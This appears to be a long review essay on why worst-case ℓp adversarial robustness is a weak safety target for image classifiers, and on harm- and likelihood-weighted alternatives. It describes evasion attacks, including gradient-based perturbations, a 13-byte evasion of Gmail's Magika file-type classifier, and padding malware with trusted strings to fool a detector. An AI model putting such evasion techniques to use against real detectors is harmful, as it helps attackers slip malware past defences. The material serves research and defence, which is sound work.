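# Limits of worst-case adversarial robustness as a safety target for classifiers, and alternatives weighted by harm and likelihood

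## What worst-case robustness measures and how it came to stand for safety

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Most image classifiers are neural networks, functions with many numerical parameters that engineers fit to labelled examples. Such a network can label unfamiliar images with high accuracy and still change its answer after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. A classifier has worst-case adversarial robustness if no change to the input within a stated size limit alters its answer. Researchers first treated the lack of this property as a puzzle about neural networks, then as a security problem, and later, in many papers, as the problem to fix to make a classifier safe.

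### One image and the ball around it

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, including cars. Each image is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a classifier receives a photograph of a car as a list x of 3,072 numbers. The file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of 3,072 numbers, and adding it to x gives the perturbed image.

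A norm turns that list into a single number that measures its size. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) describe the three in common use in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries of δ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one entry, however many others change. All three are called ℓp norms, and the ℓp ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x in the chosen norm is at most ε.

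For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255. Each image has 3,072 values, stored as integers from 0 to 255, and each value may independently move up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The set of allowed images, called the ℓ∞ ball, therefore holds up to 17^3,072 images. The usual ℓ2 budget, 0.5, allows a change of 127 steps to one value if the others stay fixed, or a little over 2 steps to every value. An image with every value moved by the full 8 steps is in the ℓ∞ ball, but its ℓ2 distance from the original is 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither ball contains the other, so whether a change counts as small depends on the norm.

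Suppose the classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Its robust accuracy is the share of images for which it gives the right answer at every point in the ball, including the unperturbed image. Nobody can check all those points one by one, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, out of reach at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier with algorithms that search the ball for an error. If the attacks find errors near 30 of the 90 correctly labeled images, the estimate is 60%. This is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might find errors near more images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) warns that when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better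 perturbation.

Certified robustness gives a lower bound on the same quantity. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer. If the proofs succeed for 45 of the correctly labelled images, certified accuracy is 45%, and the true robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. The gap can be wide because proof methods often fail on images that are in fact robust.

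Accuracy under natural corruptions is an average rather than a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, at five strengths each to images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The score averages over all of these, so one misclassified picture in a thousand barely changes it, whereas robust accuracy counts an image as an error if the classifier fails at any point in the ball. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined their measure with weights that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but the benchmark weights all 15 types equally. Its score therefore does not predict a classifier's accuracy on images from a particular camera in a particular climate.

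### From a puzzle to a scoreboard

The small-perturbation literature grew from a study of what neural networks compute. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by ℓ2 length, that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They made changes that are hard to see to a series of pictures that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, had classified correctly, and it then labeled them all "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, tailored perturbations brought accuracy to zero, while noise some sixteen times larger still left about half the digits correctly classified, even though people could hardly read them. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom finds.

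*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for adversarial examples and a fast way to generate them. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The effect grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work. The fast gradient sign method computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer), then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Training a network on both these examples and clean ones reduced its error rate on fresh attacks against MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%.

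They chose ℓ∞ because an 8-bit image file discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to one. That argument supports only a radius of about 1/255, an eighth of the radius now usual for CIFAR-10. The larger radius needs another premise, stated by Croce and colleagues, that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

This premise also made the ball convenient. If every point near a labelled image shares its label, researchers can score a classifier on endless new inputs without asking a person to label them. In the critique *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Goodfellow and his co-authors report that the norm ball was intended in the 2014 work as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy", in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 they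 judged that it had not. The best methods optimised the metric directly, and the gains seemed not to transfer to other threat models, meaning other assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

The method that did most to set the standard came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim of adversarial training as one formula:

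min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the true label of image x, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds, for each image, the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most. E is the average of those worst losses over the data. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to lower that average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and, after any step that leaves the ball, returns to the nearest point inside it. For a handful of images, they restarted this search from 100,000 random points and found similar worst losses each time. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks will not find a much higher loss. Their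 networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried, and they concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

The formula leaves out how likely each perturbation within the ball is and how much harm an error would cause. The worst perturbation in the ball sets the loss for its image, even if no camera would realistically produce it. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the true class, so mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist can incur the same penalty as mistaking one for empty road.

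Researchers' more immediate problem was measuring robustness. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to separate real gains from apparent ones. It fixes the datasets, norms and budgets, and runs the same ensemble of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entry. It excludes designs that mostly obstruct the attacker's search, such as networks with random components, and its creators invite outsiders to try to break the remaining models. With more than 120 evaluations, it gave researchers a common way to compare defences. It left open whether its score was the right target, and its creators describe robustness to small ℓp perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient".

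### From "stable" to "safe"

"Adversarial robustness" often became interchangeable with "robustness", which then came to stand for safety. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed the first change and attributed it to the popularity of adversarial distortions as a form of worst-case analysis.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest example of robustness being defined as safety. The paper was concerned with everyday hazards such as scratches, camera angles and changes of light. It assumes a region around each image within which a person would give every point the same label, and defines the network's decision as safe if its answer is constant across that region. The answer does not have to be correct, so a network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit throughout the region is safe in this sense, and so is one that returns the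 same class for every image. The paper also states that this notion of safety, unlike the older notion of risk as the probability of misclassification, does not take into account how often inputs occur.

The same wording appears in guidance for engineers. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of DeepSafe, a tool that identifies "safe regions" of the input space, where no input can receive a particular wrong label. In an unmanned aircraft's control system, DeepSafe found regions where the network always advised a weak left turn. Knowing this is useful, but showing that the turn keeps the aircraft out of trouble requires separate evidence about aircraft.

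In a 2020 survey of the field, Serban and colleagues found that papers made varied claims about safety and security but in practice used robustness as a proxy for either. This was still common in 2025, when *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, described safety in machine learning as "often equated with robustness to input perturbations". The report adds that norm-bounded attacks on vision systems are a narrow model, since practical perturbations come from rain, fog or physical changes to the scene.

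### Safety, security and the question in exact form

Part of the confusion is between safety and security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to detect accidental damage. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key. The checksum and the authentication code protect the same message, but they address different threats and have different tests of success.

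Lin and colleagues reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for resilience to deliberate attack, but note that others, including the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, count malicious use under safety too. In the broader usage, safety concerns harm from any cause, and security concerns harm caused by an attacker. This usage suits the people at risk, for whom a collision is equally bad whether fog or a vandal caused the misreading. Research on small perturbations began without a security motive, as Gilmer and colleagues note, but researchers later gave security as the reason for much of their work on defences. The current US government taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also treats evasion, the standard term for attacks on inputs at the time of use, as a security problem.

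Attacks and natural disturbances call for different targets because an attacker can choose inputs that cause errors, and one dependable method is enough, however rarely chance would produce such inputs. Goodfellow made this point in a dissenting passage of the critique by Gilmer and colleagues: the fast gradient sign method picks out a set of points with zero volume, which random sampling would never hit, yet it causes errors in most undefended models with very high probability. Fog and sensor noise are not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, so for them frequency matters most. A worst-case measure is therefore well suited to security, provided that the permitted changes resemble what attackers can and would do.

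Safety engineering defines risk in terms of harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines risk in Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013) as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Its entry for *safety* reads, in part, "freedom from unacceptable risk", and an IEC definition for one class of electrical systems adds that people should decide case by case which risks are intolerable. A textbook chapter, *Definitions and Terminology*, multiplies probability by severity, defining risk as the expected value of harm, and traces this usage to Abraham de Moivre in 1711. Another chapter, *The Notion of Security Risk*, objects that probability is misplaced in security. The objection has force because attackers choose their inputs in response to the system, so no fixed frequency describes those inputs.

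Set side by side, the two quantities look like this:

Robust accuracy = the probability, for (x, y) drawn from the test data, that f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Expected harm = the average, for x drawn from the inputs met in use, of H(x, f(x))

Here f is the classifier and H(x, f(x)) is the harm that results when the system acts on the answer f(x) to input x. The inputs met in use include whatever weather, faulty sensors and attackers actually produce. A safety requirement limits expected harm, the probability that H exceeds some intolerable level, or both. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that have no error nearby. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, this is an average over data, not a guarantee for each input. A classifier with an error close to 40 of every 100 images may do no harm if those errors never occur in use, while one with an error close to a single image in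 100 may be intolerable if that error is common on the road and the car acts on it. The question is when raising robust accuracy lowers expected harm or the chance of intolerable harm, and whether a target that weights errors by harm, perturbations by likelihood, or both would lower them further with the same resources.

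## Threat analysis: who could make the perturbations that the norm ball contains

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the perturbations in the norm ball resemble those that real attackers could and would make. They described each attack as a game, with rules for what error the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the classifier, which inputs the attacker can submit, and who moves first. Under the usual rules in the defence literature, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may add any perturbation with an ℓp norm of at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, then looked for real systems whose attackers would have to follow them.

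### What attackers are free to change

They call the set of inputs that an attacker can submit the action space, and distinguish five, from the most restricted to the least.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that a person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
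| Non-suspicious input | Any input that a person would take for a real one | People on a face-recognition blacklist enter in disguise, past guards who do not know their faces |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required payload | A spammer sends an email that must still advertise a product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

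In the boxing case, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates crop videos or film a television screen. Spammers have even more freedom because they can compose a message or an image from scratch, which leaves no original on which to centre a norm ball.

For the first row, Gilmer and colleagues looked for any product, service or system with a plausible attacker who needed the change to be undetectable. They found none, though they allowed that a case might still turn up. Subtlety often helps an attacker by giving deniability or delaying discovery, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different image. Even a norm that matched human vision perfectly would therefore describe a constraint that no known attacker faces.

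In some of the examples that defence papers offered, making the change imperceptible works against the attacker. If a driver imperceptibly alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, anyone who reviews the photograph can still read the plate. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs defeats both the software and the reviewer. Similarly, if someone imperceptibly alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger sum, a teller who looks at the image will see the true amount and reverse the payment.

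### The stop sign and the unaltered image

The most common example in the literature is a stop sign with small changes that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a particular junction could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle, and against every classifier. Researchers have made physical signs that fooled a classifier, but this took far more effort and expertise, and the signs might not fool the software in an actual car. Real attackers may also have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) remark in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

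Signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions lack signs they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. The car's designers therefore have to make it safe when the classifier misses a sign, whatever the cause. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a classifier with more errors on ordinary signs and fewer on imperceptibly altered ones is not obviously an improvement. But a car that copes with a missing stop sign may not cope with one it reads as a speed limit of 80, and a fallen sign attracts a repair crew sooner than a subtly altered one. These points give some reason to study altered signs, but not to confine the alterations to a small ball.

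In their second test, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. Suppose an undefended classifier has 95% clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowers this to 87% while raising robust accuracy from zero to 50%. An attacker who submits random unaltered images now succeeds about once in 8 tries instead of once in 20. The classifier is less secure against this attacker, even though its robust accuracy, the standard score, is much higher. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did raise test error. They also collected pictures that users of the phone app Not Hotdog had posted after fooling it, including pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone. These users presumably had no special skill in machine learning.

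The attack works best for someone who can choose among many inputs and loses little from a failed attempt. A harasser who wants to post one particular photograph cannot swap it for another that the filter misses, and a site that bans an account after its first prohibited upload makes repeated guessing difficult. In his dissent, Goodfellow wanted researchers to weight the two kinds of accuracy by how often attackers are present.

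### Too narrow and too wide

The norm ball around an input can be both too narrow and too wide as a model of what real attackers would submit in its place. It is too narrow if it leaves out inputs they can and would submit, such as a cropped video or a toppled sign, and too wide if it includes inputs they can't or wouldn't submit. To reach an arbitrary point in the ball, an attacker must control every pixel value separately. Someone uploading an image file has that control, but someone sticking tape on a road sign doesn't, because distance, light and the camera lens affect how the tape changes the pixels.

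How A and B overlap determines what robust accuracy is worth as a measure of security:

- If A lies wholly inside B, robust accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and so a cautious estimate.
- If B lies wholly inside A, it is an upper limit, because real attackers can do everything in the ball and more.
- If each set contains inputs that the other lacks, it is neither, and robust accuracy can rise while accuracy under real attack falls.

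The stop sign belongs to the last case. So do many attacks on systems that see the world through a camera.

An attacker with enough access to make any change in the ball often has a simpler way to do the same damage. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of someone who alters a medical scan so that software misses a cancer. Getting into the hospital's systems and changing the scan undetected is harder than editing the patient's record, and the result is the same. The usual evaluation also gives attackers a lot of knowledge, since most of its attacks use the classifier's own parameters. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for attackers with full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming this much knowledge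 by citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works and rely only on small secrets that are easy to replace.

Evidence from practice suggests that attackers mostly use simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small subset of the rest the researchers found tricks known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest in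 which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The company's sample consisted of pages that the detector found doubtful, so it would have excluded any page optimised well enough to look harmless. Victims may also never learn why a filter failed. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Still, the evidence has changed little since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intruders, repeats their finding of no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade such a system. It adds that outsiders cannot normally see the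 detector's gradients or query it, and that simple blind changes to network traffic are more practical.

### Whether anyone is attacking

If there are no attackers, the contents of A hardly matter. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, reaches this point by asking when a person who relies on a classifier can know that its answer is right. One condition philosophers place on knowledge, called safety, is that the belief could not easily have been false. This sense of safety is unrelated to harm. A visitor to an ordinary zoo who sees a zebra knows that it is a zebra, even though a mule disguised as one might fool her, because that possibility is too remote. If the zoo often used such mules, she would not know it even when looking at a real zebra.

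Vandenburgh applies the same reasoning to classifiers. Human judgement also fails against a determined deceiver, so the existence of adversarial examples alone does not make a classifier untrustworthy. That depends on whether its users have deployed it where such an attack is likely enough. An operator can then deal with the threat by keeping attackers away from the inputs, without changing the classifier. Vandenburgh notes exceptions. Nobody can keep attackers away from social media posts, and people who want to hide from facial recognition or bot detection have reason to keep improving their attacks.

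This test measures how close an error is to happening, but a guide to harm must also account for how bad the error would be. An improbable attack that could kill many people may deserve a defence even if it leaves everyday knowledge intact. A guide to harm must also account for what the classifier does, because that partly determines whether attackers are present. For example, once a model starts approving loans, fraudsters have a new reason to study it.

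Raff and colleagues make a similar case based on business risk. They examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In several, the attacker had an easier route, would not have achieved the aim, or could have been stopped by ordinary security measures. One attack used a pattern printed on a hat to hide the wearer from face recognition, but the pattern also shows onlookers that the wearer is hiding. They judged robust models most useful when thieves have already stolen the model or its data, and when a company ships the model to customers who can take it apart. Under their cost model, most companies do better with the more accurate classifier. The sample is small and the ratings are their own judgements, but the two situations are specific enough for an operator to check whether either applies.

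### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including ones that no one has invented yet, so certified robustness seems to avoid these guesses about method. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misread what the radius measures. It bounds the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the present label is correct. For an untouched, correctly labelled image, that change would be a successful attack, but for an image that someone has already attacked, it may be a return to the correct label. The radius alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Attacked images may tend to lie nearer a boundary and so receive smaller certificates, but the paper treats this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support.

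Their example is a classifier that ignores its input. It uses randomized smoothing, a method that labels many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common class as the answer, and computes a radius from the size of the lead:

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two leading classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In practice, the method uses cautious estimates of both shares. The classifier in the example returns the same class for every input, with a share of 0.75. If the other 0.25 goes to a single class, the radius is about 0.67σ for every input. Each certificate is valid because the answer never changes, but on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, nine in ten answers would be wrong.

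This classifier would have a certified accuracy of only 10% on a research benchmark, so its weakness would be obvious there. The weakness is harder to detect in use, because nobody has the true labels and the operator sees only an answer and its certificate.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that appears to contradict this. If a classifier answers only when it can certify radius ε around the input it has received, and otherwise abstains, then no input it answers is an adversarial example. An attacker limited to ε has moved some original image x₀ to the received image x, so x₀ lies within ε of x. The certificate at x covers everything within ε, including x₀, so both images get the same label.

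The two results are compatible. The theorem assumes that the attacker stayed within ε, and Cullen and colleagues agree that the label is then secure. It also counts an input as adversarial only if the attack changed the label, so a stop sign that the classifier misread from the start passes the check. Suppose ε is 0.5. If the attacker moved the image by 0.4, the certificate guarantees the original label, but if the attacker moved it by 0.9, the received image may lie well inside the wrong class and be certified there. The operator cannot tell which has happened without the original image. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing the attacker's limits, which was already the weak point of the norm ball. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also exploit abstention by submitting inputs that fail the check, to make the system less useful.

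The choice of norm adds a further gap, because an ℓ2 certificate of the usual CIFAR-10 radius leaves much of the usual ℓ∞ ball uncovered. Such certificates usually don't cover rotations either. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which regions to skip when searching for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues want operators to show certificates only to trusted users. They worry more about "security theater", in which operators who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions. They consider the argument that a partial defence is better than none, but reply that false confidence could cancel the gain. That is a conjecture about how operators behave, and it would not apply to an operator who understood the certificates' limits.

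### Replies on behalf of the norm ball

Mangal and colleagues state both halves of the case against the norm ball themselves. They also concede that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few have adopted certified defences. They still defend ℓp robustness on several grounds, the first being that it is a minimum requirement for using a model where security is critical. Carlini and colleagues had made the same point more carefully, saying that a model that is not robust in the ball is "almost certainly" not robust to realistic attacks, although robustness in the ball does not imply robustness to those attacks.

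Robustness within the norm ball is a minimum requirement when the attacker can make every perturbation in the ball. A person who uploads pictures to a website can do this, so they could exploit any weakness there. The requirement doesn't follow for the road sign, because the attacker may be unable to produce the pixel pattern that breaks the classifier. Even where the requirement applies, meeting it may achieve little, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. The leading ℓ∞ defence for handwritten digits failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background freely. Meeting a minimum requirement should also involve little sacrifice. Researchers disagree about whether this one must reduce accuracy, and Mangal and colleagues argue that in theory it need not.

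Carlini and colleagues offer another reason to test the worst case, which applies even if no one attacks the system. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search might find it directly. If a capable adversary cannot make the system fail, chance is unlikely to do so either. This is a good argument for searching, but it applies only to the disturbances that the search covers. Searching the ℓ∞ ball gives no such assurance about heavy fog or a tilted camera. Finding a failure deliberately also does not show that it would ever happen by chance while the system is in use.

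Another argument for ℓp robustness is that other kinds of robustness build on it. No pixel ball contains all the rotations of an image, but a single angle describes each rotation, and researchers can try to prove that the label stays the same for every angle from −10 to 10 degrees. That range is a ball in one dimension, so methods developed for pixels can help. The mathematics carries over, but a high score for pixel changes is not evidence of robustness to rotation, so someone who cares about tilted cameras should measure tilt. Mangal and colleagues also cite studies in which training for ℓp robustness did improve robustness to other changes, whereas Gilmer and colleagues thought in 2018 that the gains did not seem to transfer. Both can be right for different changes, so transfer should be tested for each one.

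Their remaining argument is that a proof needs a precisely defined set, and no one has a formula for the set of images that mean the same thing to a person. A second neural network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) illustrates what is lost without a formal definition. Early work attacked and defended simple models with well-defined objectives. Large language models have no single well-defined task to secure, and the paper argues that even tracking progress on them is harder.

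The norm ball therefore has a real advantage as an object of research, but it may not be the only formal option. Ranges of angles are also formal, and so is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, for which Cullen and colleagues note that certificates already exist. Where no formal set fits, Gilmer and colleagues suggest choosing several families of changes that preserve content, keeping some of them out of training, and testing on those. These tests prove nothing about the worst case, but they measure how a defence handles changes its designers did not prepare for, which an exact proof about the wrong set of changes would not do.

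### Where attackers persist

Attackers are certain to exist in spam, malware and content filtering, unlike in the road sign case. They profit from success, can try repeatedly, and change their methods when a filter improves. Defenders therefore have to consider the worst input an attacker could feasibly make, but they have little reason to focus on a small norm ball. For example, a malware author can rewrite anything in a program as long as it still runs and does its damage.

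Defenders in these fields often rely on more than the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block bulk attacks, including attempts to learn the system's behaviour by querying it, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the end. Spammers find it hard to learn from a failure because the system combines results from several layers and delays its verdict. An attack that fools one model in isolation may never reach that model in the full system, or may fail at another layer.

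Sometimes the classifier itself has to be harder to fool. Cylance, an antivirus company, combined a machine-learning detector with a list of trusted features to prevent false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the list from the product and inserted strings from it into malicious files, which the detector then classified as harmless. Because home users can install the product, the company cannot keep attackers from studying it, and Raff and colleagues regard robust learning as one of the few workable remedies. The attack was a rediscovery of an old trick against spam filters, in which the spammer pads a message with any number of innocent words.

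Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found a case in which small, computed changes did matter. Gmail checks attachments for known malware signatures, then uses several tools to identify each file's type so it can send the file to a specialist scanner. One tool, Magika, is a neural network that reads bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Gmail used the same parameters that Google had published, so the researchers could compute gradients on an exact copy. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases. A malicious PDF could then go to a scanner for Windows programs, which was not built to recognise it. The researchers had Google's permission and sent files only to themselves, and they got malware through the whole system.

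This is the best evidence that gradients are sometimes the attacker's easiest route. Disguising malware from a specialist scanner is laborious, and routing the file away from it avoided most of that work. However, this was a demonstration by researchers, who report very few cases of real adversaries using such methods against production systems. The attack also shows why it is unwise to assume a model is secret when its owner has put a copy online.

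Nasr and colleagues explain why distance means something different for malware than for photographs. A person decides whether an altered picture still shows a cat, but whether a file is malware depends on whether it does harm when it runs. A thousand altered bytes in a hidden comment are also no more conspicuous than ten. They still count altered bytes, an ℓ0 norm, but as a rough gauge of how difficult the attack is, which requires no fixed limit ε. Against their defence, which Google has put into service, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. They wanted to make the classifier hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, rather than unbreakable within some radius.

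## Image experiments: perturbations of equal size with different effects

People can judge whether an altered photograph still shows the same thing, so researchers can check a norm against human judgement. The two can disagree even when a photograph is shifted by only one pixel. People barely notice the shift, but it can fall outside the norm ball while changes that matter more to them fall inside it.

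Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right is hardly noticeable, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large perturbation in any ℓp norm. Suppose a CIFAR-10-sized picture is black on the left and white on the right. The shift turns one column of white pixels black, which changes 96 of the 3,072 values by their full range. This perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 1, about 32 times the usual budget, and an ℓ2 size of √96, or 9.8, about 20 times the usual budget. Gilmer and colleagues also reproduce a set of pictures that are all the same ℓ2 distance from a reference photograph, though some look far more like it than others. A larger ε doesn't solve this problem, because a ball large enough to include the harmless shift also includes pictures that look plainly different.

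Images that look different can still belong to the same class. A classifier should label a cat "cat" whether it was photographed at dusk or at noon. A more useful test of a norm is therefore whether it separates changes that preserve the true class from changes that alter it.

### Direction as well as size

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, ran this test on ImageNet. Their opening example is a photograph of a rose hip, the fruit of a rose, altered by four perturbations that each have an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each leave a recognisable rose hip, but the fourth perturbation produces a picture of another class. A classifier that answers "rose hip" throughout a ball of that radius is wrong about the fourth picture. A ball small enough to exclude that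 picture also excludes the noise and the blur, which a good classifier ought to tolerate. RobustBench's ImageNet budget is 4/255, one sixtieth of the size of these perturbations, so the example shows that the usual ball leaves out changes a classifier should tolerate, but does not show that it contains pictures of other classes.

The paper calls a perturbation "safe" if it keeps the true class and "unsafe" if it changes that class, regardless of harm. "Label-preserving" and "label-changing" describe the distinction better. A blur that leaves a stop sign recognisable counts as safe even if the classifier then misses the sign and the car drives on, while a change that turns one breed of hound into another counts as unsafe even if nobody using the system cares about breeds.

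To measure how close a perturbation comes to changing the class, Muthukumar and colleagues defined *projected displacement*. It depends on "unsafe directions": a direction u is unsafe at image x if moving far enough from x along u leads to an image of another true class. The projected displacement of a perturbation δ is

PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is the distance along u at which the true class first changes. Movement in the direction opposite to u counts as zero. The outer maximum is the largest fraction of the distance to a class change that δ covers in any direction u.

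The true boundaries between classes are unknown, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimated both the unsafe directions and g from training data. For an image x, each training image x̃ of another class gives an unsafe direction, from x towards x̃. To limit the computation, they kept 50 representative images per class, which still gives 49,950 directions for each image in the thousand-class version of ImageNet. The class must change somewhere between x and x̃, and they set g to half the distance between the two as a rule of thumb.

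In a two-dimensional example, let x be an image of class A at (0, 0). The training data contain one image of class B at (4, 0) and one of class C at (0, 10). The estimated distance to a change of class is then 2 towards B and 5 towards C. The perturbations below all have the same ℓ∞ size and the same ℓ2 size.

| Perturbation | Size | Progress towards B | Progress towards C | Projected displacement |
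|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 1 permits every perturbation with a first coordinate of at most 2 and a second of at most 5. The measure also depends on the starting image. From (−4, 0), which is twice as far from B, the perturbation (3, 0) scores only 0.75.

The score in the third row of the table is zero because no training image lies to the left of x. This shows a weakness in the measure. If a class D did occupy that region but none of the 50 representatives lay there, the score would still be zero even though the perturbation changed the label.

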